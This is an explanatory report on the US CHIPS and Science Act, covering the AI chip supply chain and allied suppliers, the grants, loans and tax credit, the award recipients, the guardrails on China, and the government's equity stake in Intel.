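# Industrial policy for AI supply chains: the US CHIPS and Science Act and relations with allies

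## Why does an AI chip depend on so many countries?

The CHIPS and Science Act, a US law enacted in August 2022, pays companies to build chip factories in the United States. Its semiconductor part, Division A, which most people call the CHIPS Act, offers grants, loans and a tax credit. Since 2025 the US government has also added tariffs on chips and taken shares in chipmakers. Congress passed the law partly because of worries about competition with China, the shortages of the COVID-19 pandemic and the supply of chips for weapons. The growth of artificial intelligence has made these worries more pressing, because AI companies train and run their models on a type of chip that comes mostly from Taiwan.

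An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do huge amounts of arithmetic in parallel. American companies buy most of the world's supply. Of the AI computing power added since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to *AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI. Following one accelerator, such as a Blackwell from the American company Nvidia, from its design to the data centre helps explain why the United States cannot simply make these chips itself.

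### Design and design software

The United States is strongest in chip design. Nvidia designs its Blackwell chips in California and owns no fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that by late 2025 Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips and supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon and AMD, all American, design most of the rest. Huawei of China accounted for roughly 6% of the chips in 2025.

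A flagship processor contains 50 to 200 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and at newer manufacturing processes engineers must follow more than 25,000 factory rules on how to lay them out. Nobody can draw such a chip by hand, so engineers use electronic design automation (EDA), software that turns a description of what the chip should do into a pattern that a factory can print. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, part of the German group Siemens, together hold over 85% of the EDA market, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026).

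Customers rarely leave the chip design software companies. These companies work with the chip factories for about two years before a new manufacturing process opens, and the factories then specify which programs a customer must use for the final checks. The design steps also run in sequence, so a team that swaps one program has to redo everything after it. For the most advanced chips, a mistake that reaches the manufactured chip costs $50 million to $100 million and sets the project back six to twelve months, so engineers are reluctant to try untested tools. Kundojjala and colleagues put yearly customer retention for the core programs above 95%.

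### Wafers, chemicals and lithography

Japan is a major supplier of chipmaking materials. Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO are the two largest makers of wafers, the polished silicon discs on which chips are built, and Japanese firms also dominate photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to form circuit patterns. These materials cost little compared with a fab, but a chipmaker may spend many months testing a new supplier's product because a trace of impurity can ruin a batch. South Korea faced this problem in July 2019, when Japan tightened export licensing on three chemicals that Korean chip and display makers bought largely from Japanese firms. Discussions of AI competition often leave out this stage of the supply chain. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* places raw materials and components at the base of the AI industry and argues that the usual emphasis highlights US strengths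 and obscures areas where China could gain.

Lithography machines project the pattern onto the coated wafer. The finest layers of an accelerator need extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds machines that use it. Nikon and Canon of Japan and SMEE of China compete with ASML only in older machines that use deep ultraviolet light, according to *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom*.

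ASML in turn depends on two German companies, Zeiss for its mirrors and Trumpf for the laser that produces the light. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, this dependence is largely why ASML can raise its output only gradually. Part of the light source comes from San Diego, where ASML bought the American firm Cymer in 2013. This American component is one reason Washington has a say in where ASML's machines go. American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, along with Tokyo Electron of Japan, are leaders in the machines that deposit and etch material between rounds of lithography.

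### Fabrication, and what a node is

Nvidia sends the finished design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry (a company that makes chips for others). Each generation of manufacturing process is called a node, and companies label nodes in nanometres, such as 28, 7, 5, 3 and, since 2026, 2. The labels once matched a real dimension on the chip, but now they are effectively version numbers, with lower numbers for newer nodes. A newer node fits more transistors in the same area and uses less electricity for each calculation.

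Both gains matter greatly for AI. An accelerator does the same simple arithmetic in thousands of places at once, so extra transistors fairly directly increase the work it can do. Each accelerator also draws around 1,000 watts, and a large data centre holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them, so power savings on each chip add up. Current accelerators use nodes of 3 to 5 nanometres, and Epoch AI estimates that TSMC controls about 90% of the world's fabrication at such advanced nodes.

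Shares are lower for the whole foundry business, including old nodes. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC had 75% of revenue, Samsung of South Korea 6%, SMIC of China 5%, UMC of Taiwan 4% and the American firm GlobalFoundries 3%, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research. Those figures leave out companies such as Intel that mainly make chips of their own design. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, includes those companies' production and expects TSMC to reach 44% in 2026. Taiwan's position can therefore look alarming or manageable depending on which companies and chips are counted, but the 90% figure is the relevant one for AI accelerators.

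At least two companies besides TSMC can now make 2-nanometre chips. Intel and Samsung both brought them to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Making them in volume is harder. Commercial success depends on yield, the proportion of chips on a wafer that work, and Samsung still has to improve its yield to win advanced orders, according to Counterpoint Research. TSMC's market share rose during those same months. TSMC also benefits from being close to the rest of Taiwan's chip industry, which has more than 300 firms covering design, fabrication, packaging and testing, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. A new fab elsewhere would not have those firms nearby when it starts.

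### Why cars and weapons use older chips

A chip that reads a brake sensor or controls a window motor needs no more transistors than a fifteen- or twenty-year-old manufacturing process can provide. These older processes are called mature nodes, and the factories that run them have often paid off their equipment, which keeps the chips cheap. Chips that switch high voltages gain little from shrinking, because they need thick structures to survive the current. Carmakers also want parts that tolerate heat and vibration and stay on sale for a decade or more, and re-certifying a replacement costs money. Much the same is true of missiles and aircraft, though there are exceptions, and the CHIPS Act also funds a Defense Department programme, Secure Enclave, to secure advanced chips for military use.

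Europe's strength is in mature chips. The EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and depends on other countries for the most advanced ones, but it does well in power electronics, microcontrollers and sensors, according to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). The United States buys mature chips from Taiwan, South Korea and, increasingly, China.

The markets for advanced and mature-node chips are connected. An AI server needs dozens of simple power chips to regulate its electricity, so a country with plenty of accelerators but no power chips could not run a data centre. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) attributes part of the growth at mature-node foundries to orders for these parts.

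### Memory, packaging and assembly

The Blackwell's processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply it with data fast enough. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor, and it is the most expensive component of the finished product. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung held 50% and 33% of HBM revenue, and the American company Micron held 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

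Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate that Samsung overtook SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, as 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. The change makes little difference to a US buyer's dependence on Korea, since both companies are Korean. Micron is American, but it has made its most advanced memory mainly in Japan and Taiwan. A fourth supplier would need years, and even the existing three cannot expand quickly, because Counterpoint expects most of the big new memory fabs to start production only in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Meanwhile, customers are bidding up prices. Revenue from DRAM, the broader class of working memory that includes HBM, rose 369% in a year, while the quantity shipped grew by only about 4%.

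The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC, which mounts them and the processor on a shared, densely wired base. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Packaging used to be the cheap, low-skilled end of the business, but it became a bottleneck for accelerators. Epoch AI calculated that the four largest American designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers; the rest of the wafers went into phones, computers and other products. TSMC has been expanding its CoWoS capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 toward a target of 125,000, by Zeng's figure. ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and Intel also offer packaging, but a designer has to rework its product to switch to them.

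By mid-2026, TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines, which make the processors, were also fully booked, according to TrendForce. The Washington think tank CNAS, in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), calls chip production a binding constraint on how fast companies can add AI computing power. Making more accelerators now requires expanding fabrication, memory and packaging together.

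The last stage is assembling the server. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron fit the accelerators into racks with processors, cables and cooling, in plants in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere. This is the easiest stage to move, and there is evidence that it is moving. According to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, China supplied 41% of US imports of data-centre equipment in 2020 and 11% in 2025, when Taiwan sold the United States $159 billion of it, Mexico $142 billion and Vietnam $86 billion. The coalition campaigns for tariffs and domestic manufacturing, and its category includes power equipment as well as servers, but the choice of category does not explain a shift that large.

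### How the US share of fabrication fell

American companies created much of the chip industry and led the world in chip manufacturing through the 1960s and 1970s. The United States still had around 37% of the world's fabrication capacity in 1990. By 2022 it had about 10%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The US share could fall without any American factories closing because Taiwan, South Korea and other countries built much of the new capacity.

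*Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act* (Sutter, Sargent and Singh, 2023) gives four reasons why chip manufacturing moved out of the United States. Other governments paid part of the cost of building and running fabs. Taiwan, for example, has covered 50% of land costs and 45% of construction costs. Operating costs were also lower abroad, even without subsidies. As fabs grew more expensive, many American companies gave up manufacturing and became "fabless", as Nvidia has been from the start, leaving production to foundries. Chipmakers also wanted to be close to their customers, the electronics firms concentrated in East Asia.

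These causes do not all have the same remedy. If fabs went to Asia mainly because of foreign subsidies, American subsidies might reverse the shift, at least while the money lasts. If they went because customers, suppliers and engineers were already there, a grant for a fab in Arizona or Ohio offsets only part of the disadvantage, and the company may need help again for the next one. Going fabless, by contrast, made American design firms richer. Nvidia did not have to spend tens of billions of dollars on factories, and few people in Washington want it to start building them.

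### Industrial policy and its three aims

Industrial policy is government action meant to change what an economy produces, or where, by favouring particular industries. Its tools include grants, tax credits, tariffs, public purchasing and state shareholdings. A tax credit for chip factories counts as industrial policy, but a tax cut for every company does not. Politicians usually defend chip policy on grounds of "security" or "resilience", terms that cover three aims that can conflict.

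Producing chips at home protects a country against foreign governments that might cut it off and against a war or blockade that stops shipping. It also keeps skills and jobs in the country. It does not protect against disruptions at home. In February 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, a winter storm knocked out power in Texas and shut the Samsung, NXP and Infineon fabs around Austin.

Producing among friendly countries, or "friend-shoring", costs less than producing everything at home because each country can keep doing what it does well. The move of server assembly from China to Mexico and Vietnam roughly fits this approach, and it created little capacity in the United States. Friend-shoring assumes that partner countries will remain friendly and reachable. Taiwan's government is on good terms with Washington, but American planners fear a Chinese attack or blockade there more than any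 other disruption.

Another safeguard is spare or diverse supply, which means several suppliers in different places, stockpiles, or factories with room to produce more in an emergency. It guards against a failure whatever the cause, and none of the suppliers has to be American. Companies seldom provide it on their own because a fab costs so much to build that its owner needs to keep it busy. In late 2026 the foundries are running close to full.

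A TSMC fab in Arizona adds to US production and moves some output away from the Taiwan Strait, but it leaves American chip designers just as dependent on one company. A project can therefore serve one aim of industrial policy well and another badly. Congress had more than one of these aims in the CHIPS Act, which directs the Commerce Department to fill gaps in the domestic supply chain and to provide a secure supply for the national economy.

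Whichever aim the government puts first, the United States cannot build this chain without allied firms. American companies can do several of the jobs along it: Nvidia designs chips, Synopsys and Cadence write the design software, Intel fabricates chips, and Micron makes memory. But Intel's most advanced fabs run on ASML's machines, and Micron makes less than a fifth of the world's HBM. Only TSMC has shown that it can produce accelerators by the million. New capacity takes years even for companies that know how to build it, which is why some of the largest CHIPS Act awards went to TSMC and Samsung.

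## How does the CHIPS Act work?

Congress created the CHIPS programme nineteen months before funding it. In June 2020 Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill offering a 40% refundable tax credit on chipmaking equipment, $10 billion to match state incentives and $12 billion for research, according to Fox Business' *US lawmakers propose $22.8 billion in aid to semiconductor industry*. In remarks published by his office, Cornyn credits Mike Pompeo and Wilbur Ross, secretaries of state and commerce in the first Trump administration, with raising the alarm before COVID-19.

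Congress created the grant programme, but not the tax credit, in an annual defence act that became law on 1 January 2021, and it appropriated no money. By that April, President Biden was asking for as much as $50 billion (The Japan Times, 2021). Members of the Senate Finance Committee then proposed a 25% tax credit for factories and tools in a separate bill. Congress combined the grant funding and the credit in one act, which passed in July 2022 by 64 votes to 33 in the Senate and 243 to 187 in the House. Biden signed it on 9 August.

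*Frequently Asked Questions* (Sargent, Sutter and Singh, 2023) describes the worries that led Congress to act. China was spending heavily to build its own chip industry. None of the world's most advanced fabrication capacity was in the United States, and the Defense Department had relied on a single domestic foundry for secure leading-edge chips for over a decade. Members of Congress also wanted highly paid manufacturing jobs. To address these worries, the 2022 act requires the commerce secretary to find, for each award, that the project is in the "economic and national security interests" of the country. The 2021 version required only that the project be in the country's interest, according to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Semiconductor incentives* record. Both wordings give the secretary a great deal of discretion.

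### Why pay for fabs at all?

The usual argument for subsidies starts from the higher cost of US fabs. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chipmakers, estimated that building a fab in the United States and running it for ten years costs about 30% more than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and 37% to 50% more than in China. They attributed 40% to 70% of that gap to foreign governments' incentives, and most of the rest to labour, construction and utilities.

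The SIA's members stood to receive the subsidies, so its figure deserves some suspicion, but independent estimates include some higher and some lower. Morris Chang, who founded TSMC, estimated in 2022 that making chips cost around 50% more in the US. TechInsights estimated in 2025 that processing a wafer at TSMC's Arizona fab cost less than 10% more than in Taiwan, because most of the expense is machinery, which costs about the same everywhere. These estimates measure different things, and the wafer figure leaves out much of the extra cost of building the fab. A one-time payment might be enough to establish a fab if its running costs are close to Taiwan's, but if they are far higher, the owner will need help for as long as the fab operates.

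The chip shortages of 2020 to 2022 built political support for the bill. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in spring 2020, and when demand for cars returned, electronics companies had already taken the chipmakers' capacity. A Commerce Department survey found that the median chip buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to under five days' in 2021. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers lost production of 7.7 million vehicles in 2021.

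The chip shortages are a fairly weak argument for the fabs that the act went on to fund, because carmakers mostly lacked mature chips. According to the Congressional Research Service, 59% of the grant money awarded by January 2025 went to projects for leading-edge processors, about 20% to leading-edge memory and only 10% to current-generation and mature chips. Congress had reserved just $2 billion for mature nodes.

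The security argument fits the leading-edge funding much better. A company buying accelerators gets the same chip whether TSMC makes it in Taiwan or Arizona, so it has little reason to pay extra for the Arizona one. But if a blockade cut off Taiwan, a working American fab would benefit the whole economy and the armed forces, including people who had never bought its chips. Each buyer pays only for its own protection, so together they pay for less than the country would want. Economists call such a benefit an externality, a standard reason for a subsidy.

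Large chip buyers have some private reason to pay for a safer supply, since losing Taiwan's chips would ruin many of them. A government also cannot easily tell which factories companies would have built anyway, so it wastes some of any subsidy. The argument for subsidies supports some spending but doesn't establish how much.

### Grants, loans and a tax credit

The act put $50 billion into a fund for the Commerce Department, $39 billion of it for manufacturing and $11 billion for research. Congress released the manufacturing money in stages, with $19 billion for fiscal 2022 and $5 billion for each of the next four years, according to the text in Tax Notes' *CHIPS Act of 2022* (2022). The last instalment was for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, but the department may keep spending until the money runs out.

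The research money pays for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, meant as a shared laboratory for companies and universities, and for an advanced packaging programme. In the first year, the center received $2 billion and the packaging programme $2.5 billion. According to BGR's *CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 Summary*, three smaller funds bring the total to $52.7 billion: $2 billion for defence, $500 million for work with allies on secure technology and $200 million for training.

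The act also allows Commerce to use up to $6 billion of the manufacturing money to support as much as $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees. Federal budget rules count only a loan's expected cost to the government, mainly from defaults and below-market interest, because most of the principal is repaid. At the full $75 billion, the $6 billion would cover a cost of eight cents per dollar lent. Companies have shown little interest, and Commerce had made only $5.5 billion in loans by January 2025.

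The act caps awards at $3 billion per project unless the president certifies to Congress that national security requires more. Biden delegated that certification to his budget director in July 2024, while the largest awards were under negotiation.

Under the investment tax credit, Section 48D of the tax code, a company that builds a plant for making chips or chipmaking equipment claims back a percentage of what it spends on the building and machinery. It does not compete for the credit, and no official judges whether the project is worthwhile. Congress did not cap the total. The company can also treat the credit as a tax payment, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, Internal Revenue Code*, so a chipmaker that owes no tax receives the amount in cash.

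Congress set the CHIPS Act's investment tax credit at 25% in 2022 and raised it to 35% in the 2025 budget law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. The higher rate covers property that enters service after 31 December 2025 (Leddy, *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*). That date favors companies whose fabs were already under construction. A company that committed to a fab in 2023, expecting 25%, gets 35% on any machine it starts using in 2026, for an investment it was going to make anyway.

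Congress did not change the credit's other deadline, which requires construction to begin by 31 December 2026. A fab can open years later and still qualify, because the deadline applies only to the start of construction. Under Treasury rules, construction has begun once the company does significant physical work or pays 5% of the cost.

### From application to payment

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency within the Commerce Department, runs the grant programme through its CHIPS Program Office. The office invited applications for commercial fabs in February 2023 and stopped accepting them in June 2024. Applicants had to show that a state or local government had already offered them an incentive, so states and cities had to bid for a factory before it could receive a federal grant. Applicants also had to describe their training plans, their likely customers and how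 they would keep the plant running without further federal money, as *Title 15* of the U.S. Code requires.

If the office judged an applicant reasonably likely to succeed, the two sides signed a preliminary memorandum of terms, a nonbinding document with a proposed award amount. The office then checked the company's finances and plans before negotiating a contract, and the amount could change. In April 2024, Samsung signed a memorandum for up to $6.4 billion. It later cut its planned investment, and its contract that December was for $4.7 billion.

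Commerce signed its first memorandum in December 2023, with the defence company BAE Systems, and announced its first final award in September 2024, to Polar Semiconductor of Minnesota. It announced the other eighteen in about two months, between 15 November 2024 and 17 January 2025, the last working day of the Biden administration. Twelve more companies had memoranda, worth about $1.6 billion together, but as of June 2026 public records showed no final award for any of them. The largest of these offers were $750 million for Wolfspeed, an American maker of power chips that went through bankruptcy in 2025, and $225 million for Bosch of Germany.

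After making a final award, Commerce reimburses the company for its spending as it reaches each milestone in the contract. The last milestone is due in October 2033. Commerce can take back some or all of an award if a project misses its dates, according to the summary of the statute in PolicyRisk's *Title 15*. Intel's 2025 agreement to give the government shares in return for its award released it from the milestones.

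The Biden administration required companies that receive more than $150 million in grants to share unexpectedly high cash flow with the government. A company must pay part of any cash flow above a level that the two sides set from its own forecasts. Total payments cannot exceed 75% of the grant, or about $4.9 billion for TSMC. Companies made their forecasts before the current AI boom filled the foundries, so the payments may yet be substantial. The House Appropriations Committee has reminded the agency of its duty to report on these agreements.

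### Who received the money?

Nineteen companies won $30.7 billion in grants for 40 projects. The table lists grants and loans separately, while the Congressional Research Service adds them together in its list of awards. All amounts are upper limits.

| Company | Home country | Grant ($ million) | Loan ($ million) | Final award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | United States | 7,865 | – | November 2024 |
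| TSMC | Taiwan | 6,565 | 5,000 | November 2024 |
| Micron | United States | 6,165 | – | December 2024 |
| Samsung | South Korea | 4,745 | – | December 2024 |
| Texas Instruments | United States | 1,610 | – | December 2024 |
| GlobalFoundries | United States | 1,587 | – | November 2024 |
| SK hynix | South Korea | 458 | 500 | December 2024 |
| Amkor | United States | 407 | – | December 2024 |
| GlobalWafers | Taiwan | 406 | – | December 2024 |
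| Hemlock Semiconductor | United States | 325 | – | January 2025 |
| Nine others | various | 531 | – | September 2024 to January 2025 |

Taiwanese companies received about $7.0 billion in grants and Korean companies about $5.3 billion, together 40% of all grants. The Korean figure includes $75 million for Absolics, a Korean-owned maker of packaging materials that is one of the nine others. The only two loans went to TSMC and SK hynix, which raises the combined share to 49% when loans are included. No Japanese or Dutch company won an award for a fab, although both countries are important in materials and equipment. This is partly because NIST ran a separate competition for large materials and equipment plants, which was still accepting early proposals until 1 November 2026.

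The memory and packaging awards also match the bottlenecks in AI hardware fairly well. SK hynix's award supports a plant in Indiana to package high-bandwidth memory, and Amkor's supports advanced packaging in Arizona. But the two grants come to less than $900 million, under 3% of the total. Without packaging in the US, American-made processors still have to be sent to Asia before they can go into servers.

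### What the grant and the credit are worth to TSMC

When TSMC signed its CHIPS Act contract in 2024, it planned to spend $65 billion on three fabs in Arizona, and its $6.6 billion grant covered about 10% of that. In March 2025 it raised its planned spending to $165 billion. The grant stayed the same, so it now covers 4%.

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, presented such changes as better value for taxpayers. He told senators in June 2025 that "4% or less" of a project's value seemed a more appropriate contribution. Nearly all of the original awards were too generous by that standard. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that grants made up 5% or less of planned spending in only two of the 40 projects. Micron brought its grants below 4% of its planned spending by promising to invest more, and Commerce gave it another $275 million. As of July 2026, the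 Congressional Research Service had found no award that Commerce had publicly cancelled or cut.

Lutnick's percentage leaves out the tax credit, which is much larger than the grant. For each $10 billion of eligible spending, TSMC's grant was worth about $1 billion under the first plan and about $400 million under the second. The credit is worth $2.5 billion at the 25% rate and $3.5 billion at 35%. The 2025 increase was therefore worth about as much to TSMC, per dollar of eligible spending, as its whole grant under the first plan.

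Not all of the $165 billion will qualify, because the credit excludes land and any fab whose construction starts after the deadline. But if only half qualified at 35%, the credit would be almost $29 billion, close to what Commerce granted to all nineteen companies combined. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2022 that the credit would cost about $24 billion over ten years for the entire industry.

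In a hypothetical example, a fab costs $30 billion to build and run for ten years in Taiwan and 30% more, or $39 billion, in Arizona. Buildings and machines eligible for the tax credit account for $20 billion of the Arizona cost. A 25% credit returns $5 billion and a grant for 10% of the eligible investment adds $2 billion, so the Arizona fab still costs $2 billion more. A 35% credit returns $7 billion, which closes the gap when combined with the grant. If the true cost gap is closer to 10%, the same $9 billion of support exceeds it by about $6 billion.

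### Has Congress extended the credit?

As of early December 2026, Congress has not extended the deadline for the CHIPS Act's investment tax credit. The latest attempt is a bill to move it back by five years, introduced on 19 November by Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, whose states host Samsung's and TSMC's American fabs. The bill is now with the Senate Finance Committee, as 박 (2026) reported in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*. The committee's Republican chair, Mike Crapo, and its senior Democrat, Ron Wyden, had already called for an extension in August. A House bill would extend the credit through 2031 and open it to makers of chip materials.

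On 30 November Congress had less than three weeks of scheduled work left to extend the credit, which is not on the list of pending bills quoted in Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026). The list does include the annual defence policy bill, the kind of law that included the original programme in 2021, so supporters could still attach an extension to a larger package. Congress could also revive the credit next year and apply it retroactively.

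SEMI (2026), a trade association for the chip supply chain, warned in July that missing the deadline would threaten billions of dollars in planned American projects. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, wants the credit to run until 2032. He argues that choosing a site, obtaining permits and building a fab take years, so a company gains more from a credit it can count on than from a high rate that may disappear. His argument has some force for projects still being planned. The current credit pays 35% to a fab that starts construction in December and nothing to one that starts in January, which rewards companies for starting early whether or not they are ready.

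Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, takes the opposite side for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He regards the credit as a hidden subsidy for data centres and wants Congress to let it lapse on schedule. The credit goes to factories rather than data centres, but demand from AI companies is now driving much of the new construction, and some of the saving presumably reaches them. Market conditions also support his case for now. Foundries and memory makers are running near full capacity, prices are rising and TSMC has attributed its faster schedule in Arizona to AI demand, so it is hard to believe that every new fab needs a 35% refund. The security case for a credit would be stronger in a slump, when companies would otherwise stop building.

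### The guardrails

Congress did not want American subsidies to free up money for fabs in China, so a company that takes an award must agree that for ten years it will not carry out any "significant transaction" involving "the material expansion of semiconductor manufacturing capacity" in a foreign country of concern. These countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the commerce secretary can add others. Companies that those governments control or have jurisdiction over cannot receive awards.

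The act makes two exceptions for "legacy" chips, which for processors means 28 nanometres or older. A company may keep its existing legacy fabs, and it may build new legacy capacity that mainly serves the local market. Commerce put numbers on these phrases in September 2023, in its final rule, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding*:

- An advanced fab in a country of concern may not add cleanroom space or production lines that raise its capacity by more than 5%.
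- A legacy fab stops counting as "existing" once such additions raise its capacity by 10% or more.
- A new or enlarged legacy fab serves the local market only if at least 85% of its output goes into products that people use in that country.

A recipient must notify Commerce before any significant expansion, even one it believes the exceptions allow. If it breaks the rule, the department may recover the whole award. An early draft counted any transaction of $100,000 or more as significant, but the final version dropped that figure and left the threshold to be set in each contract.

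Under a second guardrail, Commerce must take back the full award if a recipient knowingly does joint research or technology licensing with a foreign entity of concern on anything that raises national security concerns. Companies that claim only the tax credit face similar but not identical limits on expansion, according to *CHIPS Act* (2022), a guide by the law firm Orrick. The research rule does not apply to them, so a chipmaker could in principle refuse a grant, keep its Chinese research partners and still claim the 35% tax credit.

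The SIA objected to the legacy limit while Commerce was drafting the rule, arguing in its *Comments to CPO on Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) that Congress had expressly exempted existing legacy fabs and that the department should not restrict them. Commerce in effect answered that a fab with a large new wing is no longer the existing fab. This reading prevents a company from doubling the size of an old plant and still claiming the exemption. The 5% limit on advanced fabs most affects Samsung and SK hynix, which make a large part of their memory in China.

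### The dispute over childcare and labour

The most controversial conditions concerned domestic policy rather than China. The February 2023 call for applications required any company seeking more than $150 million to submit a plan for affordable childcare for its factory and construction workers. It encouraged agreements with building unions and favoured companies that promised not to buy back their own shares for five years. Applicants also had to explain how they would recruit women and disadvantaged workers and use small suppliers.

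Republican senators who had voted for the act, including Mitt Romney, accused the administration of adding social policy that Congress had not passed. Some people on the left also thought the list of goals was too long. The columnist Ezra Klein, who supported the subsidies, called the approach "everything-bagel liberalism" in the *New York Times*. He argued that each goal was reasonable by itself, but that a programme that had to serve all of them might fail at its main job of making chips in a country where that was already expensive.

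Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, replied that the childcare condition was meant to get the fabs built. She said the industry could not find enough technicians and construction workers, few women worked in either trade, and many women would not take the jobs without childcare. The Semiconductor Industry Association also expected a labour shortage, projecting that 67,000 of the industry's new jobs between 2023 and 2030 would go unfilled. Companies could meet the condition with a plan suited to the site and did not have to open a nursery.

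The critics were right that Congress had not written childcare into the law, but it had written in several of the other conditions. The act requires companies to commit to training and to jobs for economically disadvantaged people, and to pay construction workers the locally prevailing wage. It also directs the Commerce Department to increase the participation of businesses owned by women, minorities and veterans. Biden's executive order of August 2022 added "well-paying, high-skilled union jobs" to the priorities.

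It is difficult to show how much conditions such as childcare delayed the awards. Nineteen months passed between the call for applications and the first final award, but in that time Commerce also had to hire staff, examine the companies' finances and negotiate contracts worth billions. One applicant complained in 2024 that the process had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected", without singling out childcare. In October 2024 Congress exempted many CHIPS projects from federal environmental review, which some observers had called a bottleneck for factory construction, but it left the labour conditions in place.

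## Why does the US government now own shares in chipmakers?

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration began changing the terms of CHIPS awards. By April 2026 it had amended the awards of 14 companies, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Some amendments dropped the childcare requirements, and one gave a company two more years to finish two projects so that it could add another elsewhere. Two gave the government a financial claim on the company. Intel issued shares equal to 9.9% of its stock, and a company that GAO does not name, because the terms are confidential, gave a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later. Commerce has since asked for shares in most of its new CHIPS deals.

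### From repeal to renegotiation

On 4 March 2025 Trump told Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act and use the remaining money to reduce debt, arguing that tariffs were a better way to make companies build in the United States. Congress kept the act and raised its tax credit later that year. Meanwhile, on 31 March, Trump created the Investment Accelerator, an office in the Commerce Department, to run the CHIPS programme and negotiate better deals than the Biden administration had.

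Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's standard is that a grant should be 4% or less of a project's value. TSMC and Micron met it by promising to spend more. Samsung's grant is 12.8% of the $37 billion it plans to spend in Texas, according to the Congressional Research Service. To meet the standard, Samsung would have to raise its spending to almost $119 billion or give up about $3.3 billion of the grant. As of July 2026, it had not announced either change.

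Intel was in a poor position to promise more because it had just postponed its Ohio fab to 2030 and was planning layoffs at its American factories. Early in August 2025, Trump called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump at the White House on 11 August, and on 22 August Intel agreed to hand over the shares.

### What Intel gave and what it got

Intel agreed to issue the US government up to 433.3 million new shares for $8.87 billion, an average of $20.47 a share, which was below the market price. The government had already promised Intel all of this money. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 25 August, a notice to investors, divides it into $5.7 billion not yet paid from the company's CHIPS award and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, the military chip programme.

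Intel received the $5.7 billion on 27 August and issued 274.6 million shares. It put the other 158.7 million in escrow, and the government receives them as it makes the Secure Enclave payments. If the government doesn't make some of those payments, for whatever reason, it still gets half of the remaining shares without paying for them, and Intel cancels the rest.

Commerce also released Intel from most of its obligations. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 29 August, Commerce dropped the project milestones, the sharing of unexpectedly high cash flow, and any workforce commitments that the law does not require. The guardrails on China still apply, and Intel may not spend the money on dividends or share buybacks.

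To receive the money, Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on its projects, the full value of its award. Commerce then counted all six projects as complete, although Intel had not finished the Ohio fab. Commerce also no longer asks for progress reports on the old milestones. By April 2026 Intel had received its entire award, which was 60% of all the money Commerce had paid to manufacturers under the programme.

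The government also received a warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares, about 5% of the company, at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%, and the warrant expires in August 2030. Intel's finance chief has said the arrangement is meant to discourage a sale of the factories. If the warrant had been usable in early November 2026, when Intel's share price was about $55, the government could have bought $13.3 billion worth of stock for $4.8 billion, a discount of $8.5 billion at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. The discount was only about $1.3 billion when the deal was signed, so the rise in the share price has made the warrant a much stronger deterrent. The warrant does not oblige Intel to invest in the factories it keeps.

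The government's shares in Intel carry votes, although Lutnick had said they would not. The government must normally vote as Intel's board recommends, but it may vote as it likes on a proposal that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government. As a result, the government, Intel's largest shareholder, has to back the company's managers in an ordinary dispute with other shareholders.

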